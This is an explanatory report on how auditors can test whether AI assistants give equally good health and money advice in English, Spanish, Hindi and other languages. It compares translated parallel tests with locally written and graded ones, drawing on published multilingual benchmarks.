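# Measuring Equal Quality of AI Advice Across Languages Without Parallel Reference Answers

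## What equal advice means and why it is hard to check

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in many languages, but they usually use a single language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. A person in Manchester can ask one about a medicine in English while a person in Lucknow asks it about the same medicine in Hindi. An audit for equal advice checks whether the Hindi speaker gets as good an answer as the English speaker does. The auditor might work for a regulator, a hospital group, a bank or the company that built the assistant.

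One reason to expect advice to differ in quality across languages is that models learn mostly from internet text, most of which is in English. In Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*, the computer scientist Mohit Chandra adds that most medical education is in English, even in countries where the majority speak another language.

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) found a similar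 average, 35%, in online surveys across 16 countries, including India, Indonesia and Mexico. Of those users, 68% turn to AI when they cannot reach a health professional, so presumably nobody is on hand to catch a bad answer.

Surveys can miss the people this kind of audit is about. In the Pew survey, Asian Americans had the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, 56%, but that estimate represents only English speakers.

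Estimates of how many people use AI for money questions vary much more, probably because the surveys ask about different things. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* reports a Lloyds Banking Group finding that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or looking up information about money. In a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* gives Gallup's US figure as 18% of the three-quarters of adults who had sought guidance from anyone. That is about one in seven US adults, or tens of millions of people.

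### An imagined audit

Suppose an assistant answers in English, Spanish and Hindi, and an auditor has to say whether it serves the three groups of users equally well. The auditor begins with three questions that ordinary people ask:

- Is it safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?
- At what age does bowel-cancer screening start?
- How much may I pay into a tax-free savings account this year?

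Ibuprofen is a common painkiller, and a blood thinner is a medicine that makes clots less likely. Taking them together raises the risk of bleeding in both Lucknow and Manchester. The other two questions are jurisdiction-dependent, meaning that the right answer depends on the user's country or legal system, because health authorities choose the screening age and tax law sets the savings limit.

To compare languages, the auditor needs parallel questions, which are meant to ask exactly the same thing in several languages. Hindi needs at least two versions, because many people type it in Latin letters instead of its native script, Devanagari. In Devanagari, the first question might read "क्या मैं खून पतला करने की दवा के साथ आइबुप्रोफेन ले सकता हूँ?" In romanised text, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, it might read "kya main khoon patla karne ki dawa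 ke saath ibuprofen le sakta hoon?" Someone in a hurry might type "blood thinner ke saath ibuprofen safe hai kya?", which is romanised and also an example of code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one message.

Spanish has one script but many dialects, which are regional or social varieties with their own vocabulary and grammar. A user in Buenos Aires may write *podés* for "you can" where a user in Madrid writes *puedes*. An assistant could advise users in Madrid well and users in Buenos Aires badly, and a single score for Spanish would hide the difference.

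### What can be unequal

Suppose the assistant tells the English speaker that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that they should avoid it unless the doctor who prescribed the blood thinner has agreed. It adds that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller to ask about, and that black stools or bleeding that will not stop need urgent care. It tells the Hindi speaker only that ibuprofen may interact with blood thinners and that it is best to consult a doctor. Both answers are true, so a fact-checker would pass both. But the Hindi speaker still does not know what to take for their headache, or which symptoms to watch for if they have already taken ibuprofen.

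Factual accuracy, then, is only one part of good advice, and the easiest to count. The Hindi answer leaves out the safer painkiller and the warning signs, and it gives the user very little to do next. Incompleteness and a lack of clear next steps often occur together, but a complete answer can still be hard to act on. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven physicians rated four AI models' answers to questions about living with type 2 diabetes. One model scored well overall but was weakest, proportionally, on whether a patient could act on its answers. It explained mechanisms accurately but did not always turn them into steps. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese assistant, earned high marks for procedure with its step-by-step style, but its facts were poor in some places where safety depended on them. The panel was small and compared models rather than languages. Still, a single model could show the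 same split between English and Hindi, with answers in one language that are accurate but give the user less to act on.

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. A count of mistakes gives a muddled account of how clots form the same weight as a claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical answers, addresses this by having graders score each answer twice. One five-point scale covers content that is incorrect, misleading, irrelevant or clinically unhelpful. Another covers the extent and likelihood of harm to a user who follows the answer, from no foreseeable harm down to possible death. Because the scores are separate, a rambling but harmless answer can lose marks only on content.

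An assistant can also give dangerous financial advice by failing to notice a mistake in the question. The consumer group Which? asked AI assistants how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance for an ISA (Individual Savings Account), the British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the planted mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. An auditor who tried the same test in three languages might find that the assistant catches the mistake in only one.

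An assistant can also fail by refusing to answer, or by sending the user to a professional when the question did not call for one. "Check with your health care professional" is a safe reply but, as Scientific American remarks, perhaps not always a helpful one, and it is less useful to someone who has no doctor within reach. Failing to send a user to hospital when they need to go can be fatal, so an audit has to measure both missed and needless referrals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, an OpenAI executive told reporters in July 2026 that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it needlessly 99% of the time. An auditor would want both figures for each language, because if only one test case in a hundred were in Hindi, a model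 could get every Hindi case wrong and still score 99% overall.

The same caution applies to any single score that combines several qualities. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own benchmark, where the score is a weighted mix of accuracy and expert-graded quality. Two languages could both score 79, one with correct but vague answers and the other with clear plans that use the wrong tax limit. Their advice would not be equal, and an auditor can show this by reporting accuracy, completeness, next steps, dangerous errors and referrals separately.

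"Equal" is still ambiguous, because people ask in different ways and the advice they get depends partly on what they write. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 US adults write requests for financial advice, which were put to GPT-5.2. The model recommended holding more in shares in response to men's requests than to women's. The researchers randomly added gender labels to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender, which let them separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of the label. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the model treating identical requests differently depending on the label.

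Differences in advice across languages can be divided in a similar way. Hindi speakers may get vaguer advice because they type shorter questions, or because the model answers the same question less well in Hindi. Parallel questions measure only the second effect, though either one can leave a user with poor advice.

### Why marking against reference answers breaks down

The usual way to test a system is to mark it like an exam. Someone fixes a reference answer in advance as the correct one, the system answers, and a grader marks the reply against it. Do this in two languages and the result is an accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of questions the system answers correctly in each. (The auditor must also decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as equal, the equivalence margin.)

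Chandra and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran such a test, which Scientific American reported in 2024. They took more than 2,000 health questions from three English datasets and translated them into Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. They then compared the datasets' answers with those from GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model. The share of unacceptable replies was 10% in English, 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi.

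Those numbers are weak evidence about today's models, but the design shows what the method needs. All the reference answers were originally in English. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers, did the grading. In this case GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, and people rechecked a portion. Chandra acknowledged that faulty translation into Chinese and Hindi might account for some of the errors.

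For most languages, no better test is available. *CLINIC* (2025), which tests how trustworthy language models are in healthcare, covers 15 languages, including Spanish and Hindi, but people use assistants in hundreds of languages. According to *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), the few earlier studies comparing languages in medicine used a small number of cases, kept to multiple-choice exam questions, or did not analyse the differences between languages.

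Writing new reference answers requires experts, and even a rich company has a limited number of them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who together cover 49 languages and 26 specialties. That makes 1,274 pairings of a language with a specialty, so each physician would have to cover about five to fill them all. A Hindi-speaking cardiologist is easy enough to find, but physicians for some other pairings must be harder to find.

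Even where reference answers exist, they are hard to use for grading open questions. "At what age does screening start?" has a short answer that a grader can match once the country is known. The ibuprofen question has many good answers, which may differ in order, emphasis and length, and a grader who looks for similarity to one will mark down the rest. An expert's answer also may not be the best available. OpenAI had physicians write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated the replies of its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher. This is a company's account of its own product, but if it is even roughly right, a system could lose marks for giving a better answer than the reference.

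Many evaluators therefore use a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain or avoid. For the ibuprofen question, it might require a warning about bleeding, a safer alternative and the signs that call for urgent care, and forbid any statement that the combination is harmless. A rubric allows different wordings and can cover completeness and next steps as well as facts. Someone still has to write it, and a person or program has to apply it as strictly in Hindi as in English.

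National rules are harder to deal with. For a saver in Britain, £20,000 was a good reference answer. Translated into Hindi, it is still correct for a Hindi speaker in Leicester but useless to one in Lucknow, who cannot use a British ISA as a tax-free account in India. The language of a question does not show where the user lives. The problem is worse in Spanish, the main language of some twenty countries, each with its own tax law and health service. To answer well, the AI may have to ask which country the user means, and a marking scheme built around one number gives no credit for asking.

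Auditors can check for equal advice in three main ways. They can translate one test, with its reference answers or rubrics, into every language and compare the scores. They can have experts in each place write and grade a separate test in the local language and under the local rules. Or they can work without answers fixed in advance and compare the assistant's replies to the same question in different languages. This measures cross-lingual consistency, which is how far the replies agree in substance.

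## The case for translating one test into every language

People who favour translating one test start from facts that are the same in every language, such as the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, or how compound interest adds up. If the right answer does not depend on the language, they argue, an auditor should ask the same questions in every language, mark the replies against the same reference answers, and treat any difference in scores as a failure of the system. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed the field and found that the builders of multilingual medical tests mostly work this way, assuming one correct answer for all languages and counting variation as model error.

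The approach also takes fairly little work. A hospital group with 500 good English questions already has the reference answers, which are the hardest part to produce. To add Hindi, it needs a translation and some bilingual clinicians to check it, which is much less work than writing 500 new questions. It can run the same set again whenever the company updates its model. It can also add a language such as Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, for which it would struggle to find a ready-made medical test.

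### How the test works

The auditor begins with questions whose answers experts have already settled. Many of these are in English and come from exams or health websites. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, collected 49,147 items from 11 medical datasets and discarded 3,222 that were incomplete, badly organised or barely medical. It makes sense to remove such items before translating, because a flaw in a source question will reappear in every translation. The auditor can also deal with jurisdiction-dependent questions at this stage, either dropping the question about bowel-cancer screening or writing the country into it so that every version is about England.

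The next step is translation, which software usually does. Yang and colleagues used a program to find the medical terms and look them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs. A language model drafted a translation with the help of those terms, and the draft was then critiqued and revised in two further passes. The dictionary covered eight widely used languages but not Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, where it would probably have helped most. The reference answers need translating too, unless each is only the letter of a multiple-choice option.

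Then someone who knows both languages and the subject compares the translations with their sources. For *HealMed*, two medical experts did this for every item, and the second checked the first one's corrections. Yang and colleagues had two experts rate a sample of 300 items in each of six languages. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, used no human readers. A model translated every sentence back into English, and a second program scored how close the result was in meaning to the original. The average score was 0.91 out of 1. This suggests there were few gross errors, but such scores can stay high even when a translation loses a single word such as "not".

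The auditor now puts each version to the assistant, with any instructions also in the user's language. Yang and colleagues had medical experts write the instructions in all 12 languages they tested, because a Zulu question with English instructions would not show what a Zulu speaker gets. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, so Yang and colleagues asked each question five times, while Garg and Fetzer asked three times and took the majority verdict.

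Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because the same answer key works in every language. Free-text replies need an expert or an LLM judge. The last step is to compare the results in the two languages question by question.

### Why pairing matters

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 parallel questions in English and Hindi. The assistant gets 800 right in both languages and 70 wrong in both. It gets another 90 right only in English and 40 right only in Hindi. Its accuracy is 89% in English and 84% in Hindi, so the accuracy gap is 5 points. The 870 questions with matching results cancel out, and the whole gap comes from the other 130:

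accuracy gap = (90 − 40) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

Each score depends on how good the system is in that language and on how hard the question is. A hard question about drug doses lowers both the English and the Hindi scores. When the auditor subtracts one score from the other, the question's difficulty cancels out, leaving the difference in the system's quality between the two languages.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With these numbers, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.2 points. If the auditor had used 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 unrelated ones in Hindi and got the same two scores, the margin would be about 3 points, because luck in the choice of questions would affect each score separately.

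A worse problem with unrelated questions is that one set may draw on easier topics or sources. Garg and Fetzer gave seven models 9,088 public-health claims in English that journalists had already fact-checked, and asked whether each was true. The best models got about 28% wrong and the weakest about 44%. The models did best on claims about COVID-19 and claims attributed to government, and worst on general health and on sentences from scientific abstracts. These gaps between topics and sources were at least as large as the gaps they found between languages in a separate test.

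This gives auditors a strong reason to use parallel questions. If the Hindi test had more questions about COVID-19 and the English test had more about general health, the assistant could score higher in Hindi even though its Hindi advice was worse. The choice of topics still matters when the questions are parallel, because a small gap between languages on COVID-19 may be a poor guide to the gap on back pain. The auditor therefore needs enough questions on each topic to report the topics separately.

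### What translated health tests have found

The Georgia Tech test of GPT-3.5 cited earlier, *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest, but much later work followed its pattern. The 2,070 questions in its translated set, XLingHealth, come from a patient-information website, health FAQs and medicine queries sent in by the public. The researchers tried three translation tools on a sample and kept the best for each language, which was ChatGPT for Spanish and Chinese and Google Translate for Hindi.

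The study measured correctness by comparing each reply with the expert's answer. It measured consistency by comparing ten replies the model gave to the same question in one language, so this is not the same as cross-lingual consistency. It measured verifiability by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and testing whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

GPT-3.5 generally did best in English and worst in Hindi, with Spanish close to English on several measures. On one of the three datasets, its verifiability score was 0.85 out of 1 in both English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi. The consistency gap depended on the measure. On another dataset, repeated replies in Hindi shared about half as many word pairs as those in English but were only 3% less similar by a measure of overall meaning, so the model was varying the wording of its Hindi answers much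 more than their meaning.

The correctness results are the best known, and the detail behind them is more useful than the headline. Pooling the three datasets gives these shares:

| Reply compared with the expert's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
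| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The press reported that about 45% of Hindi replies were unacceptable, which matches the total for every row below the top one. Most of those replies gave less information than the expert's answer but did not contradict it. Contradictions were rarer, but there were 111 in Hindi against 11 in English, which was a good reason to ask in English in 2023.

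It is much weaker advice for someone using a leading model today. *HealMed* reuses some questions from one of XLingHealth's three sources and covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. On its multiple-choice and logic questions, the five proprietary models' average accuracy was between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with plenty of digital text, including English, Spanish and Chinese. On open questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 out of 5 in those six languages and 4.35 in the other three. Hindi, the worst case in 2023, is not among *HealMed*'s nine languages, so these results do not show directly how far the gap for Hindi has closed.

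Weaker models still have large gaps. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had a 26.8-point gap between the same two groups of languages. Across all 14 models in *HealMed*, accuracy averaged 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, 28.9 points lower in Zulu, and only about 6 points lower in Thai. A single average for "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text to train on, would overstate the gap for Thai and understate it for Zulu.

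The largest study of this kind supports the same conclusion. For GlobMed-Bench, Yang and colleagues asked 56 models 9,670 questions five times in each of 12 languages, collecting more than 32 million replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall accuracy, at 77%, though newer models have since overtaken both. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language.

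Yang and colleagues reported most of these gaps as statistically significant, but their test compared the five runs with one another, and all five used the same questions. Significance here means only that the gap would probably reappear if someone reran the same test, not that it would appear on new questions. The team also found gaps in a trial of 30 open-ended health conversations in six languages. An LLM judge graded the English replies in that trial while medical experts graded the rest, so a difference in strictness could account for part of the result.

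Models can score higher in another language than in English on a translated test, which suggests that such a test doesn't simply measure distance from English. Garg and Fetzer took 1,975 health claims that British or EU regulators had authorised for use on food, translated them into 21 languages and asked the same seven models whether the evidence supported each one. Accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, compared with 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy still tended to be lower in languages whose grammar was less like English.

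But all of those authorised claims were true, so a model that answered "supported" every time would have scored 100% in all 21 languages. The lower score in Persian may therefore reflect weaker knowledge in that language, or only a weaker tendency to agree. An auditor copying this design would want to mix in false claims so that agreeing with everything earned no credit.

Yang and colleagues found a stranger result on one of their six datasets, which asks whether one biomedical statement follows from another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored about 71% in Yoruba and 50% in English. It probably kept giving the same answer in Yoruba, which was often right, since it is unlikely to understand medicine better in Yoruba than in English. An auditor following the rule that any difference is the system's failure would report a failure in English.

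*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, also found that models did not consistently score highest in English. It compared five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on two multiple-choice benchmarks, XMedBench for clinical reasoning in six languages and CrossMMLU for general knowledge in seven. The models did worse in several languages with less training text, especially on questions involving spatial anatomy or culturally specific terms, but the pattern depended on the dataset. A ranking of languages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark's builders chose its questions. If they took each language's questions from a different exam, scores in English could be lower just because the English exam was harder.

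### Financial questions

There is much less evidence about money. Most financial benchmarks cover only one language, according to *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (2026), and several of the multilingual ones do not translate a single test. *MultiFinBen* (2025) includes questions that draw on documents in five languages at once, which tests whether a model can combine sources. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a contest with 200 multiple-choice questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, but the four sets are not necessarily translations of one another.

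A small pilot by Choi, George and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, comes closer. It used GPT-4.1 to translate 50 questions about the annual reports of US listed companies, along with the reference answers and relevant passages, into Hindi, Spanish and German. It then tested three other models, which avoids the risk that a model does better on its own phrasing. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and average accuracy was 82.9% in Hindi, 78.9% in English and 77.1% in German.

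Hindi's lead over English is only two questions in 50, which is too small to conclude that the models handle finance better in Hindi. On a general-knowledge quiz, the same models did worse in Hindi than in the other three languages. Choi and colleagues suggest that the financial questions were shorter and more formulaic, which left less room for translation errors. Their results at least show that an auditor cannot assume a ranking of languages in one subject will hold in another.

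The pilot also doesn't test the hardest part of financial advice. The model was given the relevant passage, and a company's revenue is the same for every reader. There seems to be no parallel test yet that uses savers' own questions about pensions, debt or tax.

### Two assumptions

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that a question has the same right answer in every language. This can be false when the answer depends on jurisdiction, and the auditor will then mark good local advice as wrong.

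The second assumption is that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original. Subtracting the Hindi score from the English score removes a question's difficulty only if both versions are equally hard. Otherwise, the translation causes part of the gap. Yang and colleagues found a possible sign of this. When they looked at questions first written in Spanish and measured the other languages against Spanish, the gaps among widely used languages were noticeably smaller than on questions first written in English. English may lead on most tests partly because its questions are the only ones that weren't translated.

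## The case for local experts writing and grading each test

People who favour local tests argue that questions translated from English can miss what local people ask about. Suppose a hospital group translates its question about ibuprofen and blood thinners into Hindi. Someone with a headache in Lucknow may instead ask about Combiflam, an Indian brand that combines ibuprofen with paracetamol. An assistant could answer the translated question perfectly and still not connect Combiflam with ibuprofen. A pharmacist in Lucknow would think to test that, unlike a translator working from an English list. Likewise, an Indian adviser would ask about the Public Provident Fund, a government savings scheme with tax advantages, rather than ISAs.

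On this view, a fair test is based on local people, rules and habits, so local clinicians, advisers and users should supply the questions and judge the answers.

### Questions from specialists

Licensing exams are the easiest source of local questions. Many countries test their doctors and financial advisers, so local experts have already written questions and answer keys that fit the local rules. But exams cover what a professional must know, which may be very different from what a patient or saver asks.

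An auditor can also commission new questions. For *Multi-OphthaLingua* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), seven eye specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in Portuguese, modelled on Brazil's specialist exams. The team translated them by hand into English, Spanish, French, Mandarin, Hindi and Filipino, and native-speaking specialists reviewed every version. This produced 1,184 questions, or about 170 per language. The method combines the local and translated approaches, because specialists from several countries shaped the test but the questions were the same in every language.

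GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, scored between 61.6% and 65.2% in Portuguese, French, English and Spanish, but 52.4% in Mandarin, 51.8% in Filipino and 50.6% in Hindi. All six models did better on the English translations than on the original Portuguese questions, by 1.8 to 7.2 points. This suggests that English's lead on most tests is not only due to its questions being the untranslated ones.

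The specialists could also see why models went wrong. The Filipino word *namamaga* can mean "swollen" or "inflamed", and GPT-3.5 always interpreted it as "swollen". That could matter in diagnosing uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. A grader who saw only an English translation might miss the problem.

However, to keep the questions parallel, the specialists chose questions whose answers are correct in every region. This excludes much of what a local test is meant to cover, such as Indian brands and tax rules.

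### Questions from patients

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) used real questions from patients. A large hospital in urban India had given cataract patients and their families a WhatsApp chatbot that took questions in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu. GPT-4 drafted each answer from the hospital's documents, and a doctor approved or corrected it. The researchers kept 749 questions whose drafts a doctor had approved unchanged, and used those drafts as reference answers. They then gave 24 models the same questions and documents. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, scored the replies from 0 to 2 on factual correctness and three other qualities.

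Factual correctness was generally lower for questions in Indian languages than in English. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average in English, at 1.62, but averaged 1.35 in Kannada, 1.29 in Telugu and 1.21 in Hindi. GPT-4 averaged 1.56 in English and between 1.26 and 1.30 in the other three languages.

The questions included local details that translated questions rarely contain. One family asked whether the patient could eat chapati and puri, two Indian breads, on the day of surgery. Some models answered yes and others advised avoiding them. Another question was in English except for the Hindi word *karwat*, which means turning over in bed. One model gave advice about when to start cooking again.

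These models are now old, and even in 2024 the gap was weak evidence of unequal advice. Patients had sent 666 of the questions in English and 83 in the other four languages combined, including 19 in Hindi. With 19 questions, changing one reply's mark from the worst to the best moves the average by about 0.1. The patients who wrote in Hindi also asked different questions from those who wrote in English, and theirs may have been harder.

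The selection of questions could also have hidden part of a gap. Gumma and colleagues left out every question for which a doctor had corrected GPT-4's draft. If Hindi drafts needed correcting more often, the exclusion removed some of the cases where Hindi speakers were worst served.

Native speakers graded a sample of replies from five models, but only on how closely each reply matched the meaning of the doctor-approved answer. Their ranking of the models matched GPT-4o's in every language except Telugu. An LLM judge may therefore do reasonably well when it has an approved answer to compare with.

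### Rubrics from community organisations

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) used no reference answers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They thought that writing good ones would take too much expert time, that many everyday health questions have no single right answer, and that fixed answers would bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what makes a reply good or bad. The researchers then sorted the topics into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, plus a catch-all. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language.

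Many of these questions were about family and custom as much as medicine. One person with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would help. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

The organisations also shaped the rubric. They wanted assistants to ask for missing details, use everyday language, reassure people without prescribing, and take account of the user's family. They disagreed on some points. One accepted slightly optimistic reassurance if the reply also directed the user to a nearby clinic, while another prioritised complete facts and references. The researchers reduced these preferences to four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and completeness without padding.

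Twenty-three native speakers then rated replies from three models, marking each criterion "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recording a spoken explanation. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the same replies and gave almost everything close to full marks. The human ratings were lower and varied about four times as much relative to their average.

Human and LLM scores for individual replies correlated at only about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two LLM judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. When choosing between two replies, people preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. According to Hamna and colleagues, people penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language that the LLM judges tended to overlook.

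This is a good reason not to let an LLM judge replace native speakers, but it does not show that the native speakers were right about the medicine. A low correlation is partly to be expected when one set of scores barely varies, and the raters said they found accuracy hard to judge. Their marks are better evidence of whether a reply was clear and useful than of whether it was correct. The researchers concluded that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

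*Samiksha*, a much larger follow-up by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, added workshops with experts to check the rubrics. It covers 11 languages, including English, and has more than 23,000 questions on health, finance, law and education. Native speakers made 150,000 assessments of replies from 17 models. Its finance questions are rare in reflecting what ordinary people want to know about money. But the writers in each language composed their own questions, so the scores have the same problem as those from *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*.

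### Four finance exams

The FinMMEval contest shows this problem most clearly. As *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* explains, its organisers took 200 questions for each language from different sources. The English ones resemble exams for investment analysts and the Chinese ones exams for accountants. The Arabic questions come from accounting and finance exams, and the Hindi ones from a collection centred on India. These are the scores of four of the competing systems:

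| System | English | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with Google Search | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with a second model reviewing its answers | 93.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini with prompts adapted to each language | 91.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 on its own | 83.0% | 77.0% | not in top five | 87.0% |

These scores don't establish whether AI is better at finance in Hindi or in English. The top row suggests that its answers are worse in Hindi, but GPT-5.2 on its own scored four points higher on the Hindi exam than on the English one.

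The organisers warn against both readings. The exams differ in content and even in the number of answer options, so the scores are not a controlled comparison of languages. The top three Hindi scores were within half a point of one another. That could be a coincidence, or it could be because about 8% of the Hindi questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

*MultiFinBen* reports that GPT-4o answered 78% of the Greek exam questions correctly but only 31% of the Spanish ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 74% and 68% on the same two sets, so a harder Spanish exam can't explain all of GPT-4o's drop. The cause could be a weakness in Spanish finance or something as simple as the format of GPT-4o's answers, and the scores alone don't show which.

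Some financial tests use local material without testing advice in the local language. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which all 256 questions are in English, and each comes with company accounts and news in five languages. A good score would show that a system can use Greek news to help an English-speaking analyst, but it would be little evidence of how well the system advises a saver in Greek. The scoring counts how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, so a reply with the wrong profit figure might lose very few points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure factual correctness.

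### Why the scores do not compare

With separate local tests, a difference in scores has at least three possible sources:

difference in scores = difference in quality of advice + difference in ease of questions + difference in leniency of grading

Suppose an assistant scores 90% on an English test and 84% on a separate Hindi one. With equally strict graders, the Hindi advice was just as good if the Hindi questions were six points harder, but ten points worse if they were four points easier. The auditor sees only the six-point difference. Adding more questions of the same kind would measure that difference more precisely, but would not separate advice quality from question difficulty and grader strictness.

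This method can show that an assistant's Hindi advice is good, or find the topics on which it is dangerous. Its central weakness is that it can't show whether the Hindi advice is as good as the assistant's English advice.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) acknowledges the same limit. IndQA is a test of Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. 261 experts wrote its 2,278 questions, each with its own rubric. OpenAI says IndQA is "not a language leaderboard" because the questions differ between languages, and plans to use it to track models over time.

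The company made comparison even harder by keeping only the questions that most of its strongest models had failed. If experts in every language keep writing questions until they find ones that the models get wrong, scores will start out low in every language. A model that is much weaker in Odia than in Hindi could then get similar scores in both.

Defenders of local tests can answer that harder questions are part of what users experience. If Hindi speakers get worse answers than English speakers because they ask harder questions, they are still worse served, and an auditor should not adjust for difficulty. This is a good argument when the questions are a fair sample of what each group asks, as real patient messages might be, but not for exams, whose difficulty depends on what the examiners wanted. Without adjusting for difficulty, the auditor also cannot tell a company whether to improve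 its model's Hindi or its knowledge of the subjects that Hindi speakers ask about.

### Ways to connect local tests

A shared rubric would at least make local graders judge replies by the same criteria. Hamna and colleagues used the same four criteria in all three languages. In a Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), panels of physicians scored replies on 11 aspects, including safety and suitability to the local setting, without knowing who or what had written them. An auditor could reuse such a rubric elsewhere, though one written in the West may penalise sound local advice. But a shared rubric doesn't correct for one set of questions being harder than another.

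Including a common core of parallel questions in every local test makes it easier to compare languages. Suppose the assistant scores 88% on the core in English and 84% in Hindi, but 90% and 78% on the remaining, local questions. The accuracy gap is 4 points on the core and 12 on the rest. The extra 8 points may mean that the Hindi writers set harder questions, or that the assistant knows less about India than about Britain. The core questions give the auditor one fair comparison, but the auditor can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

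But the core has to be large. With 100 questions instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example, and a similar pattern of results, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points, too wide to conclude much from a gap of 4. An auditor who wants a precise answer therefore has to build most of a translated test as well as the local ones.

The core can start in a language other than English. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a Rwandan dataset in which community health workers wrote questions in Kinyarwanda and researchers machine-translated them into English, using a process that linguists had checked. Four models then answered in both languages. Translating locally written questions keeps local concerns in the test while making the questions parallel.

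Real users' questions do not always work in another language or region. Hamna and colleagues had native speakers adapt 260 English questions from chatbot logs into Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then left all of them out of the evaluation. Many depended on earlier messages in the conversation, or named medicines and government schemes that might mean little elsewhere.

Another option is to compare the assistant with local clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports such a test in Rwanda. Google's Gemini-2, answering in English, averaged 4.56 out of 5, which was 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. Part of that lead probably came from length, because the doctors wrote short answers and lost marks for leaving out important information.

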